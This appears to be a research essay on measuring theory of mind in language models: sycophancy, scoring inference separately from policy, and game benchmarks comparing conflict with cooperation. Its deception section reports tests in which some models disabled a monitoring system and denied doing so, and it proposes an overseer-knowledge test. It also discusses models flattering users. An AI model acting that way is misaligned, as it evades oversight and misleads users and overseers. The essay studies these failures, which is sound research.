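Agreement doesn't show that a model is being sycophantic, because the user may be right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) illustrates this with simple arithmetic. If a user thinks that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model also answers 6, the agreement is genuine, even if the model adds that the question was insightful. If the user thinks the answer is 5, a model that answers 6 has correctly disagreed, while one that answers 5 may have given in. To be sure it gave in, the evaluator also needs to know how the model answers when nobody has offered an opinion, because it might have made the same mistake anyway.

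When a model is uncertain, a user's opinion may be a good reason to change its answer. *BASIL* (2025) allows for this by comparing the model's answers to three versions of a question: one with no opinion, one that attributes an opinion to an unspecified person, and one that attributes the same opinion to the user. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model gives an outcome a probability of 0.5 in the first version, 0.6 in the second and 0.75 in the third. In log odds (the natural logarithm of the probability for divided by the probability against), these are 0, 0.41 and 1.10. The unspecified person's opinion shifted the answer by 0.41, and attributing that opinion to the user shifted it by a further 0.69. The second shift is better evidence of sycophancy, although users sometimes know more than a stranger would, especially about their own lives.

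This overlap between learning from users and giving in to them makes sycophancy hard to remove. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found a small set of attention heads that carry the user's stated opinion to the point where the model produces its answer. Disabling them greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. But *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) warns that remedies for sycophancy may make models generally less responsive to what they are told. Evaluators should therefore also check whether a model modified to reduce sycophancy can still report what the user believes. For example, a tutoring model that avoids agreeing with a pupil's mistake only because it no longer registers the mistake can't explain it to the pupil.

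Flattery sometimes starts with a wrong inference about what the user wants. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the person behind each message. For messages about personal conflicts and requests for advice, the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation". The researchers then trained probes to detect these assumptions in the models' internal activity, and reduced sycophancy by adjusting that activity.

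In a separate survey, people said they expected more objective and informative answers from an AI system than from another person, even to the same question. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models miss this difference because they were trained on conversations between people. Outside annotators often found the models' descriptions convincing, and rated GPT-4o's 4.3 out of 5 on average. The annotators may have missed the error because it is easy to imagine someone asking a friend "was I wrong?" for comfort, even though that person may want a straight answer when asking an AI system.

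### Understanding people and being kind to them

Psychologists have studied whether children who understand other minds better also treat people better. *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12. Children with higher theory-of-mind scores tended to score higher on helping, cooperating and comforting, but the correlation was only 0.19. If both scores follow a bell curve, a child who is above average in theory of mind has about a 56% chance of being above average in prosocial behaviour, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

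The correlation was about the same whether the tests concerned thoughts or emotions, and whether or not they involved false beliefs. It was slightly stronger in children aged six and over. Imprecise tests probably make the relationship look weaker than it is, and the studies can't show that understanding others makes children kinder. Language models also learn very differently from children, so the 0.19 figure doesn't apply to them. But even in people, who usually have some concern for others, theory-of-mind skill is a poor guide to how someone will behave.

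### Deception

Deception is the use of theory of mind that worries safety researchers most. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) starts from tests by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. In some of these tests, a model could discover that a monitoring system would interfere with its task. Some models switched the monitoring off and denied doing so when asked.

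Aoshima and Akiyama ask whether such a denial is a learned phrase or depends on what the model believes its developers know. Developers might train away a learned phrase, but if the denial has a more general cause in the model, the model may still deceive people in other ways after developers correct one instance. Aoshima and Akiyama propose testing first whether a model can track what a character knows, then whether it understands the character's state of mind, and finally whether it can work out what one character thinks about another's mind. The last group of tests includes stories in which someone hides an inconvenient truth and the model has to take the view of the person being deceived.

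Aoshima and Akiyama tested openly available models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI on theory-of-mind tasks. The models had become better at general reading comprehension, but their scores fell as the theory-of-mind questions became harder. Aoshima and Akiyama conclude that none of the models was capable of scheming. That conclusion is too strong, because the models only answered questions about stories, and the researchers acknowledge that performance on stories may not carry over to conversations with users. A model could also deceive people without understanding them, if it had learned that a certain denial usually ends the questioning.

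A high score would be just as hard to interpret. GPT-5's success at arranging what characters see in NCP-ExploreToM shows that it can produce false beliefs when told to, but not whether it would do so unprompted. A more direct test would put a model in a situation where it has broken a rule, tell it in some runs that the overseer has read the activity log and in others that nobody has, and then ask what happened. If the model admits the breach only when told the overseer has read the log, its honesty depends on what it has been told the overseer knows. If it denies the breach in both cases, the evaluator has still found a serious problem, but has less reason to attribute it to theory of mind.

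### Whose aim does the policy serve?

An evaluator who measured only regret would miss the deception in the car sale. Suppose the dealer cares only about the price, and the buyer will pay €5,500 while believing in the guarantee but only €5,000 after learning that there is none. A system that says nothing has zero regret, while an honest system has a regret of €500 and so scores worse.

Regret measures whether a policy serves the aim built into the payoffs, not whether that aim is acceptable. The evaluator could combine the two by subtracting a penalty for misleading the buyer, but would then have to decide how many euros honesty is worth. With any penalty below €500, silence would still be the best policy. It seems better to rule out misleading the buyer and calculate regret only against the best honest policy. The honest system then has zero regret, and the evaluator can report separately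 how often each system misled someone.

Evolved machines can also do well by standards that nobody would accept. In Nautilus' *Is Tribalism a Natural Malfunction?*, one of Miller's colleagues recalls that the two of them set out to study primitive cooperation by having machines play the prisoner's dilemma. They ended up with a program that the essay describes as having "a taste for genocide". The machines evolved to score points, so how they treated one another mattered only if it affected the score.

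### Diagnosing a system from both scores

Gurney is right that accuracy is the cleaner target, at least where the evaluator knows the right answer, because it doesn't change with the payoffs and a system can't improve its score by exploiting people. Riemer and colleagues are right that adapted behaviour is what matters in the end, because a correct belief doesn't help a user until the system acts on it. A developer looking for a fault will learn more from accuracy, while someone deciding whether to release the system has to judge its behaviour. Both people need both scores to know what to do about a bad result or how far to trust a good one.

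In the table below, a good policy is one with low regret for an aim that the evaluator finds acceptable.

| Inference | Policy | Likely diagnosis | Follow-up test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Good | The system acts on what it infers, or its usual behaviour happens to suit this partner | Change what the partner believes and see whether the system's action changes | None yet; repeat the test with unfamiliar partners |
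| Accurate | Poor | The system ignores what it infers, or uses it for an unacceptable aim | Check whether its actions make sense for another aim, such as pleasing the user | Train it to act on its inferences, or change what it is rewarded for and allowed to do |
| Inaccurate | Good | It relies on a habit or simple rule, or the task doesn't require inference | Add partners who call for different responses | Accept it for a fixed setting; improve its inference before using it elsewhere |
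| Inaccurate | Poor | It misreads the partner or doesn't gather enough evidence | Tell it what the partner believes and wants | If it then acts well, improve its inference or get it to ask questions; if not, work on its policy too |

An evaluator who sees only a flattering answer cannot tell whether the model misread the person or read them correctly and responded badly. These failures may need different fixes. A model that correctly infers a student's politics and slants a factual explanation to match has a poor policy. More practice at reading people would not help, and might make the slant more precise. A model that comforts someone who wanted an honest opinion has misread that person, so telling it what the person wants may be enough.

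The diagnoses are only starting points. A system with inaccurate answers and a good policy may have a better estimate than the one it reports. The DeepSeek model seemed to, since it played Rock, Paper, Scissors much better than expected from its predictions. Both scores are matters of degree, so the evaluator has to decide how much accuracy is enough. That depends on the task, since even a large error about the other player is harmless if it doesn't change the best action.

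When a system scores poorly on both accuracy and behaviour, the evaluator should check the system's aim before improving its inference. A sales system trained to get the highest price by any means may do little damage while it misjudges its buyers. If its developers taught it to read buyers accurately and changed nothing else, it would get better at finding buyers it could mislead.

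## Do social models carry over from conflict to cooperation?

Developers who had built a system that models car buyers accurately, in order to sell to them, might want to reuse it to advise buyers. They could find some encouragement in Gurney's argument that epistemic accuracy generalises because it depends on whether the focal agent models the target correctly in conflict, coordination and cooperation alike, even though the payoffs differ.

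An evaluator who knows what a buyer believes can check a system's estimate of that belief whether the system is selling or advising. The same measure of accuracy therefore works in both settings, but a system that is accurate as a seller may not be accurate as an adviser.

Gurney leaves the claim about systems to future experiments. He expects coordination and cooperation to share much of his causal model's structure but with different weights, and expects commerce and communication to need extensions. With different weights, the same skill and information could produce a different level of accuracy. The model has no variable for whether the agents' interests are opposed, so its equations give the same expected accuracy for two negotiations with the same complexity, information asymmetry, tractability and sophistication, even if the parties are rivals in one and partners in the other. Only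 a change of weights could represent the difference, and Gurney doesn't give weights for either case.

### Why accuracy might not carry over

A social model learned from opponents can be wrong about partners, because opponents hide beliefs that partners try to show. In an invented example, a friendly mechanic and a seller are each equally likely to believe that a gearbox is sound or faulty. Both call it sound 95% of the time when they believe it is. When they believe it is faulty, the mechanic still calls it sound 5% of the time, and the seller 80%. After hearing "it's sound", a listener should put the probability that the speaker believes it at 0.95 for the mechanic, but only at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 0.54, for the seller. A system that had learned only from sellers and used 0.54 for everyone would be well calibrated in conflict but would badly underestimate how often people trying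 to help it believe what they say.

Games show the same contrast. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) notes that a player of Werewolf, in which a few players secretly work against the rest, has to ask why someone made a claim or withheld information. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, so a player who suspected that every hint was a trap would do badly. An earlier Hanabi program treated its partners' actions as evidence about the hidden cards.

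Detecting deception is hard in itself. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes WOLF, a test based on the game Werewolf. Language models playing werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns, and the other players judged deception correctly only about 52% of the time. The 52% figure is rough because the test treated the speakers' own reports of their honesty as the truth.

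Conflict and cooperation can also require knowledge of different mental states. To get a good price, a car seller needs to know how much the buyer would pay. An adviser needs to know what the buyer has misunderstood about the car, which a seller might never have had a reason to work out. A high accuracy score on willingness to pay is then no evidence of accuracy about the buyer's misunderstandings.

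Payoffs may also change how much a system infers. An ideal reasoner's beliefs wouldn't depend on what it stands to gain, but Gurney wants systems to reason about minds only when this is worthwhile. His complexity variable includes the stakes, so his model allows a change in stakes to change an agent's accuracy. Payoffs also affect which evidence an agent collects, as with the player who always defects against tit-for-tat and never learns that cooperation would have been returned.

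Finally, a system that always expects hostility can seem accurate in conflict. If opponents defect in 90% of rounds and partners in 20%, a system that always predicts defection will be right 90% of the time in conflict and 20% of the time in cooperation, without inferring anything about the other players. A system that assumes others share its goals would seem perceptive with partners but fail with rivals. Evaluators can detect either habit in the original setting by checking whether the system is more accurate than a program that makes the same prediction every time.

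Accuracy may still carry over, but we can't safely assume it will, even when payoffs stay the same. GPT-4o's predictions of people's actions correlated at only 0.48 between two matched worlds that differed mainly in whether people had to walk or wait.

The most useful depth of reasoning may also vary, as it did in the negotiation simulations by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij that Gurney cites. Deeper reasoning did harm in the simpler negotiations. Gurney's two explanations are that it uses up computation and that an agent that stops at the wrong level may reach a false conclusion. Negotiators compete over the terms of a deal but both gain from reaching one, so these simulations mix conflict with cooperation. They compare more and less predictable settings, which gives a reason not to use the same depth of reasoning everywhere, but they do not test whether opposed interests change the value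 of deeper reasoning.

### The same partner in three games

Riemer and colleagues ran something close to a direct comparison. Besides Rock, Paper, Scissors, their language models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which both players gain by choosing the same option but prefer different ones. The researchers wanted to rule out the possibility that the models did badly at Rock, Paper, Scissors because they were too altruistic to compete.

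In most of these experiments the partner repeated a single move regardless of the payoffs, so the model could predict the next move from the repetition alone. The table gives the share of moves that Mixtral, an open model from 2023, predicted correctly. The figures in brackets rescale that share so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 100, because random guessing is right more often in the two games with two moves than in the one with three.

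| How Mixtral gave its prediction | Rock, Paper, Scissors | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 96.7% (95) | 97.3% (95) | 97.8% (96) |
| Answering a question | 59.6% (39) | 75.9% (52) | 68.8% (38) |
| Reasoning before answering | 33.5% (0) | 79.8% (60) | 60.6% (21) |

When Mixtral completed a sentence, its accuracy was practically the same in all three games. When it reasoned first, it predicted no better than chance in Rock, Paper, Scissors but did fairly well in the coordination game. The coordination game and the prisoner's dilemma are better to compare because both have two moves, and Mixtral's accuracy in the reasoning format differed by 19 points between them against equally simple partners. Mixtral may have used the payoffs to work out what a sensible partner would do, instead of using the record of what this partner had done. An evaluator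 who used only sentence completion would conclude that accuracy carries over, but using only the reasoning format would lead to the opposite conclusion.

Mixtral's failure to act on its predictions carried over from Rock, Paper, Scissors to the coordination game and the prisoner's dilemma. With the sentence format, its regret per round was 0.542, 2.055 and 0.949 in the three games, respectively. A player who best-responded to Mixtral's predictions would have had a regret of 0.050, 0.216 and 0.098. The games use different payoff scales, so raw regret can't be compared across them, but in each game about 90% of Mixtral's regret came from not acting on its predictions. Altruism is a poor explanation, because both players in the coordination game lose when Mixtral fails to match its partner.

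### What better information is worth

Riemer and colleagues also tried to improve LLAMA-3 70B's play by changing its prompt. In one version, the model predicted the partner's move, then chose its own with the prediction in view. In others, the prompt stated the partner's actual next move. The table shows regret per round against partners that repeat one move, so each column should be read downwards.

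| LLAMA-3 70B's prompt | Rock, Paper, Scissors | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a move | 0.444 | 1.391 | 0.996 |
| Predict, then choose | 0.256 | 1.613 | 0.550 |
| Partner's next move given | 0.238 | 1.343 | 0.839 |
| Next move given, with an instruction to maximise points | 0.153 | 0.785 | 0.767 |
| Tabular learner, for comparison | 0.083 | 0.211 | 0.086 |

Knowing the partner's next move removed almost half of LLAMA-3's regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors, but only about 3% in the coordination game, which is well within the margin of error. The information should have been easier to use in the coordination game, where the best reply is to choose the same option as the partner. Perfecting LLAMA-3's inference would therefore have clearly helped it in the competitive game but hardly at all in the cooperative one.

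The technique of predicting before acting comes from Akata and colleagues, who had language models play repeated games in 2023. Riemer and colleagues report that in Akata and colleagues' Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 took turns as people typically do only when it first predicted the other player's choice. When Riemer and colleagues tried the technique in the same game, they found no benefit. LLAMA-3's regret rose slightly, though the margins of error overlap, and Mixtral's barely changed. The results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different models and a partner that takes turns calls for a different response from one that never changes its choice. But they suggest that predicting first doesn't always help, even within one game.

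In the prisoner's dilemma, having LLAMA-3 predict its partner's move before choosing its own almost halved its regret, a larger reduction than giving it the correct prediction. Defecting is the best reply whichever move the partner repeats, so a player who understood the payoffs would not need the prediction. The improvement therefore probably comes from some other effect of the prompt, such as getting the model to compare the possible results before it chooses. Evaluators should be wary of taking such an improvement as evidence that a system has begun to use its beliefs.

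Help with choosing moves did not reliably carry over between games either. When Riemer and colleagues gave LLAMA-3 three examples of ideal reasoning, its regret was lower than when it reasoned without examples in Rock, Paper, Scissors (0.121 versus 0.213) and the coordination game (0.526 versus 2.475), but higher in the prisoner's dilemma (2.773 versus 0.892). With the prompt that included the instruction to maximise points, removing the record of earlier rounds hurt LLAMA-3 in Rock, Paper, Scissors and the coordination game but cut its regret in the prisoner's dilemma from 0.767 to 0.206.

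### Partners that respond

A partner that repeats one move behaves the same way whatever the focal agent does. Riemer and colleagues also tested the reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 against tit-for-tat-style partners, and its results differed sharply between games.

| Game | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Tabular learner's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | 38.6% | 0.906 | 0.224 |
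| Coordination game | 94.5% | 0.045 | 0.468 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 88.9% | 4.789 | 0.248 |

The model predicted its partner well in both two-move games, but it played almost perfectly in the coordination game and very badly in the prisoner's dilemma. Acting on its own predictions in the prisoner's dilemma would have reduced its regret to 0.945. An evaluator who tested it only on coordination might have judged it ready to play with any partner of this kind.

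The partner followed roughly the same rule in both games, but the payoffs changed how hard its moves were to predict. In the coordination game, the model can stick to its favourite option, and a partner that copies the model's last move will then make the same move every round, which is trivial to predict. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the model beats a copier by playing whatever beats its own last move, so the partner's moves keep changing. To predict them, the model has to discover the copying rule and can't just assume that the partner will repeat itself. Some of the gap between 94.5% and 38.6% may therefore come from the evidence the games produced rather than from a loss of skill.

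### Teammates and opponents in one game

In the board game Decrypto, a player has to model a partner and an opponent at the same time. Each team has four words that it keeps secret from the other. One player gives clues to three of her team's words in a particular order, and both her teammates and the other team try to work out the order. If one of the words is "bank", her teammates will probably understand the clue "money", but after a few rounds of such clues the opponents will guess the word. "Fishing" is safer, if her teammates think of a river bank.

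*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) turned this game into a test for language models. The models did worse than people, and on key measures of play they also did worse than simple programs that represent word meanings as lists of numbers. The researchers then adapted two classic psychology experiments to the game to test three theory-of-mind abilities. The reasoning models of the time did significantly worse on these tests than older models, and the researchers liken their gaps in ability to those of children under five.

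An overall score in such a game can't show whether a model has misjudged its teammates or its opponents. Counting misunderstood and intercepted clues separately helps, but a low interception count may only mean that the clues were too obscure for either side. It would be more informative to ask the model, before it gives each clue, how likely each side is to decode it, and to compare both forecasts with what happens. Both forecasts would rest on the same evidence about the words, the clue and the moment, so the comparison would show whether the model is accurate about only one side.

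### Assistants and mistaken users

Assistance is further from conflict than any of these games, because the assistant gains nothing from the user's loss. *Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SynchToM, a test in which users' requests rest on a mistaken belief. In one case, a home cook wants to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water to make the stock for a Chinese hot pot. He thinks the paste works like a stock cube, but it's for a dipping sauce. InternLM, one of the weaker models, suggested adding egg yolk or starch to make the paste mix with the water. GPT-5 explained that the paste was a sauce and told him to make a proper broth.

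The test has 390 such cases, drawn from software engineering, education, cultural differences and personal preferences. A model receives the user's request and up to ten steps the user took while acting on the false belief. It then has to explain the belief, describe the user and solve the problem. Scoring each answer separately distinguishes inference from help, but the help is a written solution, and the user, simulated by another language model, never reacts to it.

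As GPT-5 saw more of what users had done, its solutions improved more than its explanations of their beliefs. With ten steps instead of none, its average score across the four areas, weighted equally, rose from 60 to 69 out of 100 for explaining beliefs and from 47 to 73 for solutions. In software engineering, its belief score hardly moved (68 to 70), while its solution score rose from 40 to 69. GPT-5 evidently learned a lot about the fault in the program from the extra steps, and could use that information without an account of the user's thinking.

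Ruan and colleagues also gave some models either a correct description of the user and the user's belief or a description that belonged to a different user. These are Gemini 3 Pro's average solution scores across the four areas.

| Information supplied | No steps shown | Ten steps shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 68.6 |
| Correct belief and description | 57.1 | 72.6 |
| Another user's belief and description | 38.0 | 67.8 |

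Correct information about the user helped Gemini, and wrong information did harm when Gemini had little other evidence. When shown ten steps, Gemini largely disregarded a description that didn't fit them. This is better evidence that the model uses its beliefs about the user than a correlation between the two scores would be, because the researchers changed those beliefs directly. But every user in the test has a mistaken belief. A model that learns what the user believes can rule out that explanation, and some of the gain may come from this elimination rather than from understanding the user. Adding users whose beliefs are correct would show how much. Correct information also didn't always help. With ten steps shown, it lowered the education score of another model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 71.0 to 68.1.

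In a small transfer experiment, Ruan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for explaining beliefs, describing users and solving problems in three of the four areas, leaving out cultural differences. In that area, with ten steps shown, the solution score rose from 41.9 to 48.0 while the belief score fell from 54.9 to 54.3. With no steps shown, the solution score fell from 23.8 to 13.6. So some of what Qwen learned about helping carried over, but apparently not because it inferred beliefs better. All four areas are cooperative, so the experiment does not show what would happen to a system trained on opponents.

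All these scores come from Qwen3-32B, a language model that marked answers against checklists. Its marks exactly matched GPT-5.2's in 72% of the cases compared for beliefs but only 50% for solutions, though most of the marks that didn't match were within a point.

### Rankings in different social settings

In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models to play characters in 5,702 everyday situations, such as a meeting between two former colleagues, one of whom has become much more successful. Each model first wrote its account of what the characters felt, wanted, knew and believed, and then gave its character's next line or action. At least three human annotators compared each pair of answers, judging the account of mental states separately from the behaviour.

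The researchers conclude from the annotators' comments that models are much better at understanding people than at acting on that understanding. Six of the ten most common themes in those comments were about behaviour. This is weak evidence, because people may have more to say about what a character does than about a list of mental states, and the number of complaints doesn't measure how large a shortfall is.

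The two judgements are also less independent than they look. Wang and colleagues told annotators to prefer the account without factual errors, but to count a correct insight as an advantage only if it led to better behaviour. A model that understood Jamie's embarrassment but then said the wrong thing would gain no advantage from that insight over a model that missed it. This may be a sensible way to judge a conversation partner, but it makes the inference score depend partly on policy. And since the characters are fictional and the annotators were judging which account was better, the score measures people's preferences more than accuracy.

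The models' rankings changed with the setting, which is the finding most relevant to carry-over. Rankings in workplace, neighbour and business scenes were close to those in conflict scenes, which the researchers attribute to how often such scenes contain a conflict. Rankings in romantic scenes, friendships and role-playing games matched the conflict ranking noticeably less closely. A developer choosing a companion chatbot by its results in arguments could therefore choose the wrong model. But romances differ from arguments in much more than payoffs, and a change in ranking can come from tone or style as easily as from inference. Wang and colleagues generated their scenes from a plan that labels each one as zero-sum, negative-sum or positive-sum, depending on whether the parties' total gain is fixed, shrinks or grows. Ranking the models separately for each label, and separately on mental states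 and behaviour, would test Gurney's claim better than ranking them by type of relationship.

The study also gives a reason for caution about automated marking. On 152 of its comparisons, individual annotators agreed with the experts' verdict 84% of the time, while four leading language models agreed with it only 43% to 45% of the time. Marking was easier for Qwen3-32B in SynchToM, where it could check answers against a known truth, but its verdicts on what counts as a good solution are open to some of the same doubt.

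### Holding the target fixed

In these studies, conflict and cooperation always differ in more than their payoffs. The number of moves, the partner's behaviour, the story or the mental states in question may also change. A cleaner experiment would keep the target agents and the evidence about them fixed, change only the focal agent's payoffs, and compare its accuracy and regret between conflict and cooperation.

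Two simple games would be enough to test this. In both, the target chooses left or right, and the focal agent sees the same record of the target's earlier behaviour. In the matching game, the focal agent earns a point for choosing the same side as the target. In the avoiding game, it earns a point for choosing the other side. If the target goes left with probability 0.7, the best policy is to go left in the first game and right in the second, which earns 0.7 points per round in both. Choosing at random earns 0.5, for a regret of 0.2. An agent that wrongly thinks the target usually goes right earns 0.3, for a regret of 0.4. A given mistake about the target therefore lowers a rational player's score by the same amount in both games, unlike in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, where the same mistake can lower the score in one and have no effect in the other.

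The targets should be more varied than a program that repeats itself. Some could have a hidden goal on one side, some could hold a false belief about where that goal is, and some could follow a habit. The evaluator would then know the targets' beliefs and goals as well as their moves, and could score the focal agent on all three. To keep the evidence the same, the targets must not react to the focal agent, and the evaluator should show it recorded behaviour so that the agent's moves don't affect what it sees.

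The evaluator would ask for the agent's estimate on a copy of the conversation, as researchers already do in games of conflict. *Confident at the moment of action* describes MafiaScope, which queries agents in the game Mafia about one another's roles after every public statement. The queries run on a copy of the conversation that is never fed back into the game. MafiaScope then scores the answers against the true roles and relates them to the agents' votes.

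The word "opponent" might lead a language model to predict hostility whatever the payoffs are, so both games should refer to "the other player". The evaluator could then replace that phrase with "opponent" or "partner", keeping the payoffs the same, to measure the effect of the wording alone.

A system that does well in the avoiding game, which has the payoffs of a conflict, could show any of four patterns of results in the matching game.

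| Accuracy in the matching game | Regret in the matching game | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Inference and policy both carry over, for targets like these |
| Same | Higher | Inference carries over, but the system can't turn it into cooperative action |
| Lower | Higher | The payoffs affect what the system infers, and its actions suffer |
| Lower | Same | The errors don't change the best move, or the system's moves don't depend on its stated estimates |

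The first pattern would support the stronger reading of Gurney's claim, and the second would support his case for keeping the two scores separate. The third would most weaken his hope of attaching any policy to a finished model of other people, because changing the payoffs would have damaged the model. The fourth calls for a follow-up in which the evaluator supplies the true probabilities and checks whether the moves change.

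Changing the payoffs for a finished system doesn't show how training on opponents affects it. To test that, developers would train one copy on the avoiding game and another on the matching game, then test both copies on both games with new targets. If the copy trained to avoid people predicted them as well as the copy trained to join them, its developers would have some reason to reuse it. They would also need a version of the games in which the targets know the payoffs and can respond, because real people become guarded when they sense a rival. Accuracy could then fall in the avoiding game because the targets revealed less, even though the system's skill hadn't changed.

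Of these studies, Riemer and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the fixed-target test. When its partners repeated a single move, they did not react to the payoffs, and the experiment measured both accuracy and regret. But Rock, Paper, Scissors had a different number of moves from the other games, the payoffs were on different scales, and the models were asked about nothing harder than a move the partner had already made up to 99 times. Mixtral's accuracy fit the first row when it completed sentences but not when it reasoned, so even a well-controlled version of the experiment would have to repeat the comparison with several ways of asking.
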